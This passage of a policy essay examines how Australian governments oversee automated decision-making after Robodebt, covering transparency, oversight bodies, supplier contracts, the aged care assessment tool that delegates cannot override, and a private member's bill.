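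Approval at launch would miss later changes, though. In their NSW research, Weatherall and colleagues found many systems that could technically run without the human who now makes the final decision. Their hypothetical example was cameras that detect drivers using a phone or not wearing a seat belt. Officials typically check the images now, but as the technology becomes more accurate, an agency could drop that check without buying anything or changing the system. The public, and even senior officials, might not notice. Monitoring is therefore needed to catch changes that the initial approval can't. The example also suggests that removing a human from the process should require a new approval.

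The seven authors may not all have the same confidence in checks at the start. Carney's 2026 article has a section on why "front end" preventive measures are problematic for mass decision-making in human services. Carney supports exploring new regulatory bodies and proactive oversight, but treats law as only one form of control, alongside political and managerial ones. That fits the history of Robodebt, in which political pressure for savings caused much of the harm.

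### Who should oversee

Anderson agreed with the seven that the government should deal with external oversight as part of the framework rather than later, but did not name a body for the job, not even the Ombudsman's own office.

Weatherall and colleagues had explained why the existing bodies might not be enough. The Ombudsman can investigate and review but cannot direct an agency's use of AI, and the Digital Transformation Agency is only advisory. They compared this with Canada, where the directive on automated decisions rests on specific powers held by the Treasury, and with the United States, where a president can give orders to the federal executive. They also quoted an earlier proposal by Weatherall, Henry Fraser and Aaron Snoswell for an AI body that would have the "final word" across government. Because that proposal was about AI, the body would also need responsibility for ordinary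 software to catch another Robodebt.

Sacher and Santow preferred an AI Commissioner who would give independent advice and help coordinate reform, while existing regulators would get the powers and resources to enforce the law. This would avoid putting all the expertise in one place, which Weatherall, Fraser and Snoswell also thought would be a mistake. The risk is that agencies could ignore a commissioner who can only advise.

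The power to give orders would not be enough either. An overseer with the power to stop Robodebt would have had no reason to use it if they believed what Social Services told the Ombudsman about the scheme. Whatever body the government chose would need to see the legal advice and the business rules itself, and have staff who could compare them.

### How much to disclose, and to whom

The Department presented transparency as something to balance against confidentiality. Qualified transparency tries to avoid a single balance for everyone by giving different people different amounts of detail. A person with a debt might get a plain explanation of how the agency calculated it, while an auditor gets the code.

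The AIIA proposed a quite similar "tiered approach". Agencies would publish plain-language summaries and case studies and tell people when they used ADM. Only oversight bodies would see detailed technical information. The association opposed publishing business rules and algorithms directly because of the risks of fraud, intellectual property theft and outsiders misreading complex code.

The Royal Commission wanted independent experts to be able to examine the rules, but under the AIIA's scheme a law professor like Carney would see only the summary. Sacher and Santow would instead have agencies publish business rules and algorithms unless this would objectively compromise the system or its purpose. They would also give anyone with a right to reasons a technical explanation that an expert could test.

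Confidentiality would have been a poor reason to withhold Robodebt's averaging rule. Averaging is simple division, so there was no valuable secret to protect, and recipients could not have used the rule to change the figures their employers had already sent to the tax office. The case for confidentiality is stronger for systems that select people for fraud investigations. A general exemption for commercially valuable information would cover much more than those systems, and Anderson warned that commercial interests could defeat transparency because agencies will buy most ADM systems from commercial providers. Anderson wrote that if the rules stay unpublished, the framework must provide another means of independent scrutiny. Anderson's model was the tribunal's review of adverse security assessments, where people can contest a decision while the secret material stays protected.

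Anderson also rejected the idea that some systems are too complex to explain. An agency can accurately describe the information a system used and give a simplified account of its rules. It owes people reasons even if the technology makes them hard to provide. If an agency can't maintain that transparency, the government could ban the system.

Carney, who co-wrote the submission, may want more than "qualified" transparency. His 2026 article has a section titled "The Case for Unqualified Transparency of ADM Algorithms".

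### Writing access into the contract

A duty to disclose is of little use if the agency doesn't have the information. Weatherall and colleagues illustrated this with *O'Brien*, a 2022 tribunal case in which someone asked the NSW Department of Communities and Justice how it calculated rental subsidies. The request included the source code, but a company, Northgate Public Services, owned the calculator and controlled the servers it ran on. The calculator appeared inside the department's own software, so the department still formally made each decision.

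That arrangement created a gap in the freedom-of-information law. If the department had explicitly contracted out the service, the contract would have had to give it an immediate right of access to relevant information. Because the department had only bought software as a service, the law did not treat the decision as contracted out, and this duty did not apply. Anderson cited the same case and one from Victoria about a behavioural interview program. In both, the reviewing body found that the agency did not "hold" the information explaining the system.

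This is perhaps the most useful of the submission's five recommendations, because none of the Department's options dealt with contracts. An agency can insist on access to code, test results and records before it signs, when the supplier still wants the sale, but afterwards it may have to rely on the supplier's goodwill. The NSW Government already required contracts to give agencies the information they need to meet their legal duties, though Weatherall and colleagues thought the problem might be too complex for such a directive to solve. Software suppliers increasingly rely on other suppliers, so the company that signs the contract may not have access to everything either.

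The AIIA did not discuss contract terms, but it accepted that oversight bodies should see technical detail. Its members would therefore find it hard to object to a contract clause that gave an auditor access to that detail. A clause that gave the tenant in *O'Brien* the same access would meet much more resistance.

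## What government and Parliament have done since

The consultation on automated decisions opened in November 2024, and in July 2026 the federal government was still promising to develop a framework. Between those dates, Parliament added a disclosure duty to the Privacy Act, the government tightened its rules on AI, and the health department started using a program to set older people's home care funding. The law did not let officials overrule the program, even when they thought the result was plainly wrong.

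### The Senate committee and the consultation results

A Senate committee on the adoption of AI finished its report soon after the consultation opened. Its chapter on this subject, the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, draws on the NSW study that Weatherall led. The committee thought the study's findings would probably apply to all Australian governments. The Attorney-General's Department told the committee that it had not comprehensively audited how much federal agencies used ADM.

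The committee recommended that the government implement the Royal Commission's recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, which had only asked it to "consider" the changes. The committee also wanted people to have a right to ask for meaningful information about how an agency or business makes substantially automated decisions that significantly affect them. The government had already agreed to that right in its September 2023 response to a review of the Privacy Act.

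Much of the committee's reasoning was about AI, particularly biased training data and models nobody can explain, neither of which was a problem in Robodebt. ADM+S had told the committee that Canada's directive on automated decisions was an appealing model, partly because it applies regardless of the technology, though the centre worried that it prohibited nothing. The committee reported this evidence but did not recommend a Canadian-style directive.

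In August 2025 the Attorney-General's Department published *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, a three-page summary of its consultation. The Department had received 41 public submissions and 20 survey responses, and had held eight roundtables. Twenty survey responses are too few for the percentages to mean much, although no respondent wanted looser rules for machines than for humans. The main themes included several of ADM+S's requests, such as checks before launch and continuing audits. People also wanted exemptions only in exceptional circumstances. The summary does not mention penalties, an independent regulator or contracts with suppliers.

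The Department took no position on any of this and promised only to consider the feedback. It said it was "considering the development" of a framework, although the government had written in November 2023 that it was committed to developing one.

### Rules for AI, and a duty to disclose

A new version of the government's policy on the responsible use of AI took effect in December 2025. Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, sets out its main duties. Kate Chaney is an independent member of the federal Parliament, and the paper is an argument for a new law, so it looks for the policy's weaknesses. By its account, agencies must:

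- keep an internal register of the ways they use AI, and name an accountable official for each;
- assess the impact of an AI tool before using it;
- monitor the tool, have a process for reporting incidents, and report to the Digital Transformation Agency;
- publish a general statement about their use of AI.

This is a real improvement on the 2024 version, which Weatherall and colleagues had criticised as too weak.

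But the policy still covers only AI, so Human Services would not have had to register or assess Robodebt's averaging, or name anyone responsible for it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide, last updated in March 2025, covers rules-based systems, but agencies do not have to follow it. The AI policy is not legislation, and Chaney doubts that anyone checks compliance closely. She cites ADM+S research suggesting that some agencies do not comply, but does not name the researchers.

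The Privacy Act duty covers more systems, including simple rules-based ones, because it refers to computer programs. Parliament passed it in 2024 with a two-year delay. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include key details about the use of automated decision-making, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains. The Act binds federal agencies and many businesses.

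Its weakness is that a privacy policy is a general document. An agency does not have to tell someone that a program decided their case, or show them the calculation. The Senate committee wanted people to have a right to request an explanation, but Parliament left it out. The government is now consulting on a second round of privacy reforms.

Even basic disclosure would be an improvement for many agencies. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a study of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to use ADM, which the Information Commissioner's office published in January 2026. Four agencies disclosed that they used it, and nine mentioned it without confirming that they did. The study doesn't prove that the other 19 were concealing anything, since some may not use ADM, but people reading their websites couldn't tell whether they did. In June 2026 the Information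 Commissioner was still developing guidance on ADM transparency, LSJ reported.

### The aged care assessment tool

Support at Home, the federal program that pays for help in older people's homes, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. An algorithm uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels for continuing support, and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority. An official called an assessment delegate then formally makes the decision.

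Julia Atkinson, a health department official, told Senator David Pocock that the delegate "is not permitted to override the classification generated by the algorithm" (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*). According to HelloCare (2025), guidance from May 2025 had let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, so the department had once thought a national tool and human discretion could work together.

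An appeal doesn't restore the discretion. Chaney, relying on press reports, writes that a reviewer can only reassess the person and enter the new answers, which may take up to 90 days. That helps if the first assessor recorded something wrongly, but if the fault is in the algorithm, the reviewer will get the same bad result again.

In this case, unlike the earlier ones, the law supports the agency's approach. Revenue NSW bypassed a discretion that the Fines Act gave to an official, whereas the aged care rules remove the discretion. Carney had imagined a lawful version of Robodebt, and the aged care tool is the closest example so far, with the large qualification that nobody has established how often it is wrong.

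Some people who complained had asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened, and the tool put them on a lower level of support. iTnews reported in July 2026 that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of more than 200,000 a year, that is fewer than one request for every hundred assessments. Most people may have been satisfied, or they may have been too ill or tired to appeal, or seen no point in a review that would use the same algorithm.

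About two months before the program began, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a report on why agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. In April 2026 the Ombudsman opened an investigation into the tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

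EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings, which the Ombudsman published on 26 October. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, that its public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers produced a result, and that it had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The Ombudsman also called the tool a "technological black box". The finding on 17.2 is a little harsh on the department, because the Royal Commission addressed that recommendation to the Commonwealth and one department could hardly set up an auditor for all of government.

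The department argues that money for aged care is limited and a standard method shares it consistently. This is a serious argument, because if every assessor could raise the funding level, two people with the same needs might get different amounts depending on who visited them. The department also cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and changes to the algorithm based on the 2024–25 assessments. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. So the department apparently launched a version that had not been tested. A compulsory check of the kind ADM+S proposed would need to apply to the final version, including the rule against overrides.

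The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct. It recommended that delegates be able to substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The second ground is very wide, since more help is nearly always in someone's interests, and a department with a fixed budget would understandably resist it. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

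Earlier in the year, the Coalition, the Greens and Pocock had sponsored a bill to let assessors override the tool when it underestimated someone's needs. According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would also have required more open decision notices and allowed backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since the program began. Before the Senate vote, the government promised its own change, which Ageing Australia, a provider body, described as human intervention when a result is "clearly incorrect". The Senate passed the bill anyway. It then stalled in the lower house, where Labor moved to shut down debate, Aged Care Insite reported.

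The department also let staff edit an assessment after completing it. In The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, an expert criticised this change as inefficient. It could do more harm by making the records less reliable for anyone auditing the algorithm, because an assessor who can change the answers but not the result has a reason to adjust the answers until the result looks right.

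On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, fourteen months after the program began. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027. According to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, a Senate committee called in its interim report for immediate legislation to allow overrides.

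The same problem could arise in disability support. The government's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", including discretionary ones. Edward Santow, who co-wrote the Human Technology Institute's 2025 submission, objected that automated decisions would become harder to review. UTS (2026), the university that houses the institute, accepted that humans don't always make better decisions than machines, but warned that the bill reduced many of the protections that apply when a human decides. Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, had wanted to ban automated decision-making for discretionary decisions.

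### A promised framework and a private bill

The July 2026 announcement was one of five priorities in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Ministers said the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework to "better regulate" ADM in federal agencies. They mentioned AI as one reason for the framework but did not limit it to AI. They gave no date and did not say whether the framework would be legislation or include an oversight body. The government had made much the same commitment 32 months earlier, so the announcement added little beyond naming the responsible minister.

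On 7 September Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, and Monique Ryan, another independent, seconded it. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes the bill as a way to implement recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists its main elements as openness about where agencies use ADM, human oversight with a power to override high-risk decisions, and a right to a fast review. Agencies would also have to tell people when automation had determined an outcome, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

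Chaney based the bill on the March paper, which has more detail. It proposes a public register of every ADM system, with test results and an explanation of how each one works. Agencies would assess the risks before launch, and an independent body such as the Ombudsman would make sure they followed the rules. Outside reviewers could remake a high-risk decision themselves instead of running the tool again, which would fix the problem in aged care.

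The power to override depends on someone classifying a use as high-risk, and Anderson had warned that agencies may judge the effects of their own systems too narrowly. Requiring a human check also has limits, as Revenue NSW's green lights showed. Chaney also cites a survey in which more than 80 per cent of 761 people were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but all the respondents came from one Perth electorate. The larger obstacle is that the bill cannot become law without the support of the Labor government, which has a majority in the lower house.

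### How the steps compare with the submission

The August 2025 summary and the July 2026 announcement adopted none of the five ADM+S recommendations. The table compares the other steps with those recommendations. Its information on the AI policy comes from Chaney's account, and its information on Chaney's proposals comes from the March paper.

| | Enforcement and accountability | Checks on whole systems | Independent body | Transparency | Terms in contracts |
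|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | No | Partly: monitoring | Partly: a body to monitor | Partly: explanations on request | No |
| AI policy | Partly: AI only | Partly: AI only | No | Partly: AI only | No |
| Privacy Act duty | Partly: disclosure only | No | Partly: disclosure only | Partly: general information | No |
| Aged care changes | No | Partly: one review after launch | No | Partly: some details of the algorithm | No |
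| Chaney's proposals | Partly: binding rules, no stated penalties | Partly: agencies assess their own systems | Yes | Yes | No |

Chaney comes closest, and may go further than ADM+S did on transparency. The paper proposes that agencies by default publish how each system works, with as few exceptions as possible for commercial secrets or the risk of people gaming the rules. But an agency can publish only what it has, so a register entry for the rent calculator in *O'Brien* would have lacked the source code unless the contract gave the department access to it.
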